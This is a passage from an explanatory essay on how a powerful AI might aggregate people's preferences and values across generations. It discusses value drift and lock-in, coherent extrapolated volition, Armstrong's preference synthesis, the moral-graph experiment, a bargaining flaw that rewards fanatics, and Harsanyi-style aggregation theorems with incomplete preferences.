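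He would be happy with a galactic civilisation whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, so he isn't arguing for keeping things as they are. But he wants later people to inherit, among other things, *metamorals*, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. Telling improvement from mere change requires a "criterion of improvement", and he thinks only human brains contain the one we care about.

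Grace points out that Yudkowsky's examples are a special kind of small difference. Each removes one value completely, whereas the drift in the 95 per cent example might weaken many values a little and remove none. Yudkowsky's argument is a strong reason to prevent the loss of boredom or consciousness, but a much weaker reason to prevent people from caring 5 per cent less about novelty than their parents did.

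In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks where the argument leads if we take it strictly. Two utility functions can agree about ordinary cases and still disagree completely about extreme ones. A powerful AI that maximises a slightly wrong function may therefore produce a world that is no better than random when measured by the right one. But people's values also differ slightly. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with perfect experiences inside a machine, which Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. People who want to maximise happiness agree on a great deal with people who only want to minimise suffering, yet with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer to empty it.

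Taken to its limit, this reasoning would lead a person to trust nobody else with the future. She couldn't even trust the person she will be next year, because she might read a book or fall in love and want something slightly different.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and takes it as a reason to question the premises and to think more about who holds power than about whose values are exactly right. People have never shared one utility function, and they live together partly because nobody can rearrange the whole universe. A reader of his essay added that ordinary population growth fills the world with people who have different values, and that this hardly seems to make the rest of us worse off. But Carlsmith warns that a balance of power won't protect humans if none of the powerful care about them.

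This moves some of the blame from drift to the maximising AI. A society whose values have drifted by a third may still be a decent place to live if no one can impose a single goal on everything. If an AI maximises an aggregate without limit, small errors in the aggregate matter far more, including errors already present when its designers locked it in.

Even if only a few futures are very good, today's people need not control the outcome in detail. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) grants that, without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. But very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, and aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Later people could likewise reach one of the few very good futures if they were aiming at what is good. They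 would need to inherit that aim, but not most of today's opinions about how to achieve it.

### Hanson on change as the normal case

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson answers the fear of AIs with alien values by arguing that we should expect our human descendants to have alien values too. He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, as anthropologists have shown, and that over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He also assumes that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If all three assumptions are true, some of us could live alongside people whose values are very different from ours.

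Robin Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) counts AIs among our descendants, because most of what people now pass on is culture, and AIs are learning ours, including friendship, music, law and democracy. He thinks evolution gives us no reason to favour our own generation over our descendants, however strange they are. In his debate with Grace, he said it was neither feasible nor fair to deny descendants the choice we had about what to become. He compared this with people in 1960 deciding in advance what all future computers could be like.

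He also worries about what we would lose by preventing change. He thinks most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that followed if they had understood them, and he believes the public did so with nuclear energy. If every generation had such a veto, progress would stop. Humanity might never leave the solar system, because the first colonists to leave would be beyond anyone's control.

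The fact that values have normally changed doesn't show that the changes were good, much less that the next one will be. The evolutionary argument has the same gap, because the fact that natural selection favored an attitude is no reason to hold it. Grace replied that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. That seems right, and Hanson's history doesn't refute it. Hanson's stronger point is that an AI able to block every change its makers would have disliked would also have blocked many changes that we now regard as progress.

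More recently, Hanson has become worried about drift himself. He discussed his essay *Beware Cultural Drift* on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), where he observed that old people see even their culture's deepest values change. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his explanation that cultures improved because there were many of them and the successful ones spread. He argues that this works only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and random changes inside each culture. Otherwise, a culture will gradually pick up harmful habits. On his account, a few hundred national cultures have largely merged into one, and wealth and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die.

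Readers of *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* dispute whether low birth rates will let fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish dominate within two centuries. One commenter replied that a lot can happen in 50 to 100 years, and that the Amish may change as they grow, perhaps rediscovering liberal values.

Hanson's two positions are compatible, because he objects to drift that selection doesn't correct. He judges a change by whether the culture can still survive and spread, while Yudkowsky asks whether people with human standards would call the change an improvement. A change can pass one test and fail the other. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that selection will shape descendants of any kind in almost any environment. If mobs punish everyone who breaks their rules, for example, selection will favour descendants who are good at pleasing mobs. Bostrom's *The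 Future of Human Evolution* explores scenarios in which evolution keeps producing greater complexity while everything we value disappears. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks we have no strong reason to rule it out. Restoring competition between cultures might therefore correct the drift that Hanson fears while speeding up the kind that Yudkowsky fears.

### The fear of freezing mistakes

*Value lock-in* occurs when one set of values controls the future and nobody can revise it. Rulers who tried to keep their subjects' values from changing eventually died, and their successors changed course. An AI that pursues one objective indefinitely would remove that limit.

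The main argument against lock-in is that today's values are probably wrong in ways we can't see. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* argues from humanity's moral track record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. It also discusses the argument that we have reason to distrust some of our values because of how natural selection shaped them. In *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill treats ongoing moral catastrophes as one sign that the future could easily fall far short of the best possible one.

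An aggregate of everybody's preferences would correct some errors of this kind. If an AI had added up the utility functions of everyone alive in 1800, it would have counted enslaved people as well as their owners, so it might have opposed slavery even where the law allowed it. It would have done much worse with mistakes that nearly everyone shared, or whose victims it didn't count, such as cruelty to animals. Counting more of the people alive at the time wouldn't have helped with those, because the people who might have noticed the mistake hadn't been born.

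Drift can be as permanent as lock-in. If people stop caring whether their beliefs are true, later generations may not want to start again, even without an AI enforcing the result. The possibility of moral error is therefore a reason to keep values open to correction, which is different from letting them drift freely.

### How much control should anyone seek?

In a later essay in the same series, *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith discusses C.S. Lewis's warning about a generation of "conditioners" who gain the power to decide what all their descendants will value. Lewis compared good teachers to old birds teaching young ones to fly, because they pass on a morality that they obey themselves. Conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who shape young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis believed in an objective moral law and thought that, without one, shaping other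 people's values could only be tyranny. Carlsmith sees an uncomfortable resemblance between the conditioners and people who hope to give a powerful AI its goals. Even if a worldwide democratic process chose those goals, the people taking part would be very few compared with everyone who came after them.

He disagrees with Lewis that any such influence must be tyranny. Someone who creates a person who loves joy, instead of a person who cares only about paperclips, overrides nobody's wishes, but she would override the paperclip lover's wishes if she broke into his house and rewired his brain. The person who loves joy is also as free as anyone else. He can think for as long as he likes and do what he wants, even if his creator knew what that would be.

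This distinction helps only a little with an AI that influences which people will be born. A dictator could fill the future with happy copies of himself, all devoted to his regime, without altering the values of anyone who already exists, and Carlsmith accepts that this could be tyranny. Most values also pass from one generation to the next through upbringing. A small child already exists, so raising her isn't like creating someone from nothing, but she has no settled values for a parent to consult. Carlsmith describes her as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent.

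For people who already have values, he thinks it matters whether they consent to the influence, whether they understand what they are getting into, whether they can leave, and whether the method is argument or direct interference with the brain. It also matters what the unwanted values lead to. He thinks it would be permissible to stop a Nazi from murdering children by shooting him with a dart that permanently made him kind, if nothing else would work. He sees using the dart on a peaceful neighbour who likes stacking paperclips as very different. An AI that followed this reasoning might resist drift towards violence but allow drift towards odd hobbies.

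Carlsmith doesn't think the present generation should avoid all influence on later values. If it stands back, other people or blind natural forces will shape those values instead, and he sees no reason to think either is always better. But he wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irreversible choice, and he wants the process to be fair and inclusive. An aggregate fixed soon after the first very powerful AI appears would make such choices before humanity had become much wiser, unless it reflected a strong wish among the people counted to leave them open.

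### Letting values change for good reasons

Some participants in the debate on Friendly AI want humanity's values to change for good reasons, such as a new fact or a contradiction that people discover in their own views. They would be troubled if their present opinions became permanent, since they expect some of them to be mistaken, and at least as troubled if humanity's values drifted at random. Yudkowsky's demand for a criterion of improvement is a version of this position.

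A sum of utility functions over world-histories can represent this wish too, but an AI maximising the sum might still keep values as they are. For Ann, Ben and Cy, a large enough risk of aimless drift outweighs the appeal of free revision, just as a large enough risk of the engineered future E did. If their utilities for a history of aimless drift totalled 1.2, the AI would keep today's values in place unless free revision had more than about a 78 per cent chance of going well. The AI might also be able to raise that chance, perhaps by exposing manipulation or keeping societies varied enough for people to compare different ways of living.

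Those numbers are invented, and the result depends on what people want for their descendants. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson mentions an informal poll in which most respondents worried far more about AIs with different values than about humans with different values, because they presumed that the humans would still share much more of what they cared about. This is weak evidence, since his followers aren't a representative sample, and people who worry less about human drift may still dislike it. Respondents may also have been picturing the next few generations rather than the twentieth.

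The middle position also needs somebody to decide which reasons are good. A devout person may think that her great-grandchildren could lose their faith only through bad reasoning or temptation, while an atheist may think that only bad reasoning or temptation could make them keep it. The standards by which people judge reasons can drift too. If each generation keeps 95 per cent of its parents' standards, the twentieth will judge its own changes by standards that the first would mostly not recognise. A designer who holds those standards fixed locks in one part of today's values, probably the part that matters most for correcting the rest. If the designer lets them change, people today can't be sure that they would consider their descendants' reasons good.

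## Can the AI add up what people would want after reflection?

Designers who want values to change only for good reasons could have an AI predict where those reasons would lead. The AI would then add up people's *extrapolated preferences*, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The main proposals for doing this draw on people's existing views about their own wants and values.

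### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of people's desires about their own desires in 1971. Someone who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, and someone who wants to stop wanting cigarettes has a *second-order desire*. Frankfurt thought that being a person requires caring about which of one's desires leads to action. An addict who hates his addiction cares about this, but a creature that follows whichever desire is strongest doesn't, even if it is clever about getting what it wants.

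In 1974 the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey discussed a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. This sounds like a contradiction, but one utility function can contain both preferences if it covers what the smoker wants as well as what he does. Here are some invented numbers for a smoker called Paul:

| | Paul smokes | Paul doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
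| He wants cigarettes | 5 | 2 |
| He doesn't want cigarettes | 0 | **9** |

Paul would rather smoke as long as he has the craving, but he would most like to have neither the craving nor the cigarettes. An AI that maximised this function wouldn't hide his cigarettes, because that would lower its value from 5 to 2. The AI would try to rid him of the craving, and let him smoke if that failed.

Amartya Sen proposed in the 1970s that people can rank whole preference orderings. A woman might order outcomes one way by her own interests, another way by her sympathy for her friends and a third way by her moral principles. She could think it best to act on her principles and worst to act on her interests alone, even if she usually acts on her interests. She goes further than Jeffrey's smoker, because she is comparing different ways of ranking all the outcomes.

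Frankfurt and Jeffrey wrote about a person's attitude to her own desires. Sen's method extends easily to other people. For example, a mother could rank the preference orderings her son might grow up to have. But a procedure that starts from second-order desires may still cover only a person's own values, depending on how it uses those desires.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky called his 2004 proposal *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Most friends would make that correction without thinking about it. CEV makes much larger corrections, and makes them for everybody alive. The AI models each person's mind and predicts what that person would want if they

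- knew more facts,
- thought for longer and more clearly,
- were more like the person they wish they were, and
- had grown up further in the company of other people.

If Paul were more like the person he wishes he were, he wouldn't want cigarettes, so his extrapolated preferences probably wouldn't include them. Yudkowsky added the last condition because people develop their values together, and someone who reflected alone in a padded cell might end up with very different values.

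The AI also tracks how reliable each prediction is. *Spread* is uncertainty about what the person would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once, so its distance is short. Other results might take him years of study to accept, and some might never make sense to him.

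The AI considers people's wishes about the extrapolation at the start. Before it asks what Fred's desires imply, it asks which of them he wants it to take into account. This risks circularity, because the AI can't ask how Fred would define wisdom if he were wiser without already having a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky's solution is to work in rounds. The AI can ask how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more, make the simulated Fred wiser in that sense, and then ask him again, though each round takes the simulated Fred further from the real one.

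The AI then looks for wishes that people share. A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity can outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake today.

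Later in the same essay, he withdrew these rules about agreement from the AI's starting instructions. He thought people might want to replace the whole procedure, and that rules requiring compromise would be hard to remove if removing them also required compromise. He came to see CEV as a first step, whose output might be a different procedure, a constitution or no AI at all.

It is unclear whether any of this amounts to a weighted sum. A reader of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) thought that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's theorem about the limits of ranked voting. If that is right, the AI should add up the utility functions that people would have after reflection. But a sum ranks two futures the same way regardless of which would happen if the AI did nothing. The cheesecake rule depends on that default, because it treats prevention differently from action.

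CEV captures preferences about other people's future values, because the AI works out what people would want it to do, and they may want it to influence what others value. Yudkowsky accepted that this is dangerous. If 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might vote to have the other 20 per cent grow up selfish too. He refused to rule this out in advance, because programmers who adjust the procedure until they like its results are no longer finding out what humanity wants. He also thought that extrapolated humanity might adopt a bill of rights that bound every later system for ever, even if people changed their minds.

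Preferences that conflict have much less effect. If, after reflection, Ann still wanted to keep today's values and Ben still wanted later people to revise them freely, the AI might find no agreement and not act. Later people would then revise their values without interference, which is roughly what Ben wanted. A rule of acting only on shared wishes therefore favours whichever side is content for the AI to do nothing.

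### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a method that stays closer to people as they are. His raw material is the judgements people make when they imagine a situation, for example that one outcome is better than another, that something they did was a mistake, or that someone is behaving foolishly. Each judgement is a *partial preference*, because it covers a few features of the world and says nothing about the rest. The method has four steps:

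1. The AI collects partial preferences from reasonable situations. Someone who walks past a restaurant and fancies sushi has one, and so does someone who would have fancied it if he had walked past. The AI ignores judgements that people would make only under drugs or after brain surgery, since almost anyone can be brought to endorse almost anything in that way.
2. It collects people's preferences about their own preferences, and uses them to raise or lower the weights of the partial preferences.
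3. It puts the partial preferences on a common scale, multiplies them by their weights and combines them into one utility function.
4. If a person has strong views about how the AI should combine her preferences, those views can change the method itself.

Suppose Paul's craving adds 6 to the score for smoking and his fear of illness subtracts 4. The total is 2, so the synthesis favours smoking. If his wish to be rid of the craving halves the craving's weight, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the synthesis counts against smoking.

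Unlike the table of Paul's utilities, the synthesis could lead an AI to take away his cigarettes while he still craved them, an outcome he scored at only 2. Giving less weight to an unwanted desire doesn't get rid of it, and Parfit's example of someone in agony showed how badly things can go when we discount desires people would rather not have. The synthesis would avoid this mistake if it also included Paul's preference about living with an unsatisfied craving.

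Armstrong adds only some preferences together. He observes that people would be horrified by a future in which lifespans were a third as long, or a dictator had taken over, even if some other improvement nominally made up for the loss. For preferences about what kind of person one is, he suggests using a smoothed minimum, so that a high score on one can't easily compensate for a very low score on another. This doesn't conflict with Harsanyi's theorem, which applies only to combining different people's utility functions.

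Armstrong wants a single utility function because inconsistent preferences tend not to last. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If he will pay a penny for each swap, he can keep cycling through the three toppings until he has no pennies left. An agent that notices the problem has a reason to drop one of the three preferences, and which one it drops may depend on chance. Armstrong doesn't believe there is a best utility function, so he aims for an adequate one. He thinks starting with it is much better than letting an AI drift until its goals happen to become stable.

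Dai objected that Armstrong's method could lock in people's values before anyone has settled the philosophical questions behind them. The method treats each person's preferences, corrected by that person's own standards, as final. If *moral realism* is true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, following those preferences could lead to a terrible outcome. Dai also thinks many people have bad standards for judging their own preferences. Because different standards lead to different values, a moral realist can't regard all of those values as correct.

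Dai gave the example of William MacAskill, who tries to work out his values by doing philosophy. To extract MacAskill's preferences correctly, the AI would have to learn how to do philosophy well, and nobody knows how to teach it that. Dai had a small hope that people would find a method for philosophy that seems clearly right, as they eventually did for science. Otherwise, he wanted countries and companies to coordinate so that competition didn't push anyone into value lock-in.

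Armstrong replied that he would follow a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, and that telling people those reasons would also bring them into the synthesis. If someone's standards were terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. These replies help while people are still designing the AI, but not once it is running with a fixed utility function, unless that function already gives it a reason to accept corrections. Letting designers decide whose standards are terrible also gives them some of the power that the method was supposed to leave with each person.

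The synthesis can include preferences about other people's values, but only at one stage. If a mother thinks it would be bad for her son to grow up dishonest, that judgement is a partial preference and enters her utility function. Her preferences about preferences set the weights only of her own preferences, so they can't reduce the weight of her son's wish to deceive people when the AI constructs his utility function.

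### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe a procedure that they have tried on real people in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in making choices and care about for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open that day and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy reflects a value, because people don't care about opening hours for their own sake.

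Participants see a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as how to handle disobedient children. A language model interviews each of them about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering, and writes the result on a *values card*. Participants then compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser in that situation. The researchers record each judgement as a link from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting network, which they call a *moral graph*, shows which values people regard as improvements on others.

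They tested this on a representative sample of 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive questions. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. Slogans such as "pro-choice" give a chatbot little guidance, but the cards were specific. One value was to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another was to help her find people with more wisdom and life experience who could offer perspective. A chatbot could act on both values in the same conversation, even though the people who support them might vote for opposite abortion laws.

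Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if other people hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top of the graph, although nobody had told the system whom to treat as an expert.

These results are encouraging, given how sharply Americans disagree on these questions. But approval of a process isn't evidence that the values it selects are wise. The participants also had little to lose, since they were deciding how a chatbot should answer three questions. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work, and they acknowledge that their approach is less suited to conflicts where one side can gain only at the other's expense.

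The moral graph records which values participants judge wiser, but not by how much. It therefore doesn't sum utilities or need a common scale, but it can't show that one person cares far more than another. The judgements could also run in a circle, like the preferences about pizza, so a designer needs a further rule for choosing which value the AI should follow.

Participants can express some preferences about how other people form their values. Someone who thinks a chatbot should encourage the girl to choose for herself has a view much like Ben's, applied to one conversation. But no participant compares whole futures, so the graph doesn't show whether people would accept a slightly poorer world in 2100 in exchange for more freedom to revise its values. Researchers could ask about that directly, but participants would be judging a situation they had never experienced.

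### When the order of reflection matters

A person's own standards can lead to different results after reflection, depending on which one the AI applies first. Suppose Paul wants to disregard any desire he is ashamed of, and also any shame that comes only from his strict upbringing. He craves cigarettes, and his shame about the craving comes only from his upbringing. If the AI applies the wish about shameful desires first, it drops the craving, and dropping the shame afterwards doesn't bring the craving back. If it applies the wish about his upbringing first, it drops the shame and keeps the craving.

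Armstrong accepts that his starting choices are partly arbitrary, including how strong a person's views must be to change the method. He compares the project to giving an AI a racing car design that has only four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and letting it complete the rest. Either result might be adequate for Paul. The arbitrariness is harder to accept when the AI has to choose between keeping today's values and letting later people revise them. That choice might also depend on which of someone's standards the AI applies first.

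CEV could treat such a case as spread and leave it alone. Yudkowsky would also let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement, but not search through every possible order, because with enough attempts it could make almost any wish look like humanity's. Two orders could still produce different but internally consistent sets of wishes. Yudkowsky recognised that different starting definitions might settle into different final ones, and was content as long as the result was a good place to live. A technical choice by the programmers could therefore decide what values people have in a thousand years.

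The moral graph involves much less reflection, so its results have less room to diverge. But participants said they finished the interview with a better idea of what mattered to them. If a chatbot can clarify someone's values in half an hour or so, one that asked different questions might have clarified them differently. Researchers could test this by giving the same people two versions of the interview, several weeks apart, and comparing the cards.

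### When reflective people still disagree

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect agreement. Some disagreements rest on mistakes about facts, and others on desires people would rather not act on. He also argued that when two groups hate each other, their hatred cancels out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

That last argument assumes that people who care about everyone want the same things for them. But people who want to convert the whole world because they love everyone may still want this however long they reflect, and equally loving people may still want to prevent it.

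In his later account, Yudkowsky says the AI should ignore areas where people disagree. If nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people differ about pizza toppings, the AI should keep people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their toppings. He thinks people can agree on a procedure more easily than on its results. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to program an AI with the rules of evidence and accept its answer, and they will find this easier before they know the answer. People whose own values had not come out on top still approved of the moral graph, which modestly supports his view, although they had seen the result.

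He still worries that most people might be selfish at heart. Suppose that 90 per cent of humanity, after full reflection, would want a world in which they could own artificial people and hurt them. He suggests the following safeguard:

1. The AI works out what everyone's extrapolated preferences jointly favour.
2. It predicts whether the people who contributed to the project would, after reflection, accept this result. They can only accept or reject it, so they can't adjust the details.
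3. If they would reject it, the AI repeats the calculation and leaves out those parts of people's wills that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to.
4. If the contributors would reject the new result too, the AI shuts down.

Yudkowsky sees some justice in the third step, because someone who would happily exclude others can't fairly complain about being excluded. The safeguard seems sensible, but it gives a veto only to the contributors. People born later have none, and neither do the artificial people, who are protected only if the contributors care about them. The safeguard also departs from his view in 2004, when he opposed building in corrections against a selfish majority and thought the programmers should have at most an off switch.

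### When some people wish others harm

Even if the AI predicts everyone's considered wishes perfectly, it still has to merge them, and a bad rule for merging can give extra power to cruel people. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* identifies this flaw in a rule that Yudkowsky had suggested. Bostrom devised the rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. It gives each person a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates bargain before they vote. They must bargain as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome, although the votes are counted in the ordinary way. This assumption is meant to protect minorities, since without it any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

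Suppose 1 per cent of people are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. They would settle for a lesser punishment if they could be sure of it. The numbers are invented:

| Future | Score for a fanatic | Score for anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 0 | 1 |
| Lesser punishment | 0.1 | −10 |
| Maximum punishment | 1 | −20,000 |

If there is no deal, the delegates must act as if there were a 1 per cent chance of the maximum punishment. Everyone else's expected score would then be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20,000 ≈ −199. The lesser punishment gives them a guaranteed −10, which is much better, so their delegates agree to vote for it. The fanatics' delegates agree too, because a guaranteed 0.1 is better than a 1 per cent chance of 1. The parliament therefore votes to punish 99 per cent of humanity, although it could have chosen the good future. The fanatics can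 demand more when the threatened punishment is worse.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky called the objection more than sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a random vote. He calculated that if hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, 1 per cent of the population could claim the entire future in return for doing no harm.

A weighted sum can have the same flaw. If the scores in the table were already on a common scale, the good future would win easily. But range normalisation shrinks the 20,001 points between the best and worst futures for everyone else to 1, and the 11 points between the good future and the lesser punishment to 0.00055. With each group weighted by its size, the good future scores 0.9900 and the lesser punishment scores 0.9905, so the AI chooses the punishment. The maximum punishment is so terrible that most people seem hardly to mind the lesser one by comparison.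 If the maximum punishment scored −2,000 instead, the good future would win. The result therefore depends on the worst thing a very clever AI can think of, which seems an absurd way to decide how much people mind being hurt.

One reader thought that nobody would still want eternal torture for others after proper reflection, so the problem wouldn't arise in practice. Another pointed out that the problem doesn't require torture, since five people sharing out cake and spankings would face it if one of them were a sadist. Cederborg argued that the rule rewards whoever is most determined to hurt others, whatever the population is like. He also stressed that the flaw went unnoticed for years, and other proposals may have undiscovered flaws too. This is a good reason to be cautious about any rule for merging wills, including ones that look fair.

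Cederborg thinks the underlying problem is that the AI adopts preferences about a person over which that person has no real influence. Steve, for example, is one voice among billions when the AI decides what to do to him. Cederborg suggests that the AI should count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone, because the AI would ignore their wish to punish people. The AI would still count a mother's hope that her son will be happy, which a ban on all external preferences would exclude.

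The rule works less well for preferences about the values of people who don't exist yet. Those people can't approve of anything, so a wish about their values would count only if it expressed concern for their well-being. If someone wants all later generations to share his religion for their own good, the AI would have to decide whether he is right about what is good for them, or whether his sincerity is enough. It could instead predict whether later people would approve once they existed, but if it engineered them to be content, they would approve of that too.

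## Does a beneficial AI need an aggregate objective at all?

A designer might try to avoid deciding whom to count, what to filter out and how far to extrapolate by not adding up preferences at all, but Harsanyi's theorem seems to rule this out. If an AI meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and never goes against a unanimous preference, then its choices maximise some weighted sum of people's utility functions. Even if the designer refuses to set the weights, the AI will act as if it had them, and they may be weights that nobody would defend.

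Giving up one of the premises also looks unattractive. A reply under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines an AI that sometimes goes against everyone's preferences, and a programmer who adds an exception requiring it to take any option that is best for every person. The exception is hard to object to, yet the patched AI doesn't meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. If even this improved version is irrational, the original must have been worse.

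### Sums that nobody computes

The participant in Mennen's thread who imagined a parliament of delegates answered that the parliament doesn't compute a weighted sum, even though one may describe its choices. Delegates only have to produce decisions, so nobody needs to write down Ann's utility function over world-histories.

The weights that fit a procedure's choices can also differ from one decision to the next. In Mennen's maximin example, where A, B and C were worth 0, 1 and 4 to x and 4, 1 and 0 to y, the rule always picked B. A weighted sum picks B over A only if x has at least three quarters of the weight, and B over C only if x has at most one quarter, so no single weighted sum fits both choices even though each choice fits some weighted sum. Mennen would reply that this is what is wrong with the rule, since both people would expect to do better under a plain sum. So the as-if argument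 is only as strong as the case for making an AI consistent across all its decisions.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues deny that rationality requires so much consistency. The usual argument for this requirement is that others can drain an inconsistent agent's money, as with Yudkowsky's pizza eater. The argument is supposed to apply even to an agent with *incomplete* preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

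Suppose an agent can't rank a violin against a holiday, even when £10 is added to the violin. It might swap the violin and £10 for the holiday, then swap the holiday for the violin alone, and so lose £10. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the philosopher Elliott Thornley with a solution, which is for the agent to refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the violin and £10, it won't accept the violin alone, so it avoids the loss even though its preferences remain incomplete.

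They add that for many utility functions no agent could compute fully consistent choices in a reasonable time, so a real AI would only approximate them. They also point out that "it maximises some utility function" is nearly empty as a description, because it's true even of an AI that does nothing. This point is weaker against Harsanyi's sum, which is made up of people's own utility functions, because an AI that did nothing while everyone wanted help would violate the Pareto condition. But if we can only work out an AI's weights from its choices, the weights don't help us decide what to build.

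### Leaving some comparisons open

If an AI may have incomplete preferences, it doesn't need a single set of weights. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, work out what remains of Harsanyi's result in that case. They use a set of utility functions to represent a person who can't compare every pair of options. The person ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. Given the Pareto condition and a technical assumption, a set of weighted sums of individuals' utility functions represents society's preferences.

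If the people have complete preferences and only the AI's are incomplete, the AI's preferences amount to a set of weightings. For example, the designers might give Ben and Cy a weight of 1 each and agree only that Ann's should be between 1 and 2.

| Ann's weight | K (keep) | R (revise) | E (engineer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | **2.1** | 1.0 |
| 2 | **2.9** | 2.6 | 1.0 |

E comes last whatever Ann's weight is, so the AI rejects it. The AI doesn't rank K against R, but they aren't tied. A tiny improvement to R would break a tie, and here it would still leave the two unranked.

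The designers still had to choose the range. If they had allowed every positive weighting, only unanimous preferences would count and the AI couldn't even reject E, which Cy likes best. A narrow range settles more questions but is closer to a single set of weights. People may agree on a range more easily than on a number, which is an advantage, but the range still determines whose wishes can prevail, as the number did.

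Individuals can be undecided too. Ann is undecided if her score for R depends on which book she reads. If one function in her set gives R 0.5 and another gives it 0.2, R's total with equal weights is anywhere from 1.8 to 2.1, and the AI can decline to compare it with K's 1.9. But the theorem also allows society to be more decided than its members. The AI could act on just one of Ann's functions without violating the Pareto condition, and the theorem doesn't determine which one it should pick.

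Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives *should* have gaps like these. His argument comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can meet these four conditions, other things being equal:

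- Quality: there is a perfectly equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Inequality aversion: take any high, middle and low level of welfare. For any population at the high level, there is a larger one at the low level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both had the middle level.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
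- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.

Each condition is hard to reject, but together they produce a circular ranking. Suppose that a welfare of 100 is very high, that 3 is very low, and that 999 million extra people are enough for the inequality condition to apply.

| Population | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|
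| 1 million people at 100 | – |
| 1 million at 101 and 999 million at 1 | At least as good (dominance addition) |
| 1,000 million at 2 | At least as good (inequality aversion) |
| 1,000 million at 3 | Better (egalitarian dominance) |
| 1 million people at 100 | At least as good (quality) |

The first population would have to be better than itself. Any AI with a complete ranking therefore breaks at least one condition, including an AI that maximises a sum of living people's preferences. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build in a particular violation while people disagree so much about which one is acceptable. He also worries that pooling only existing people's preferences may lead to a "dictatorship of the present".

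He would have the AI treat some of the comparisons as uncertain. At least two must be uncertain, because if only one were, the other three would imply an answer to it. The AI could instead assign a probability to each comparison being right. Every complete ranking gets at least one of the four comparisons wrong, so the four probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more.

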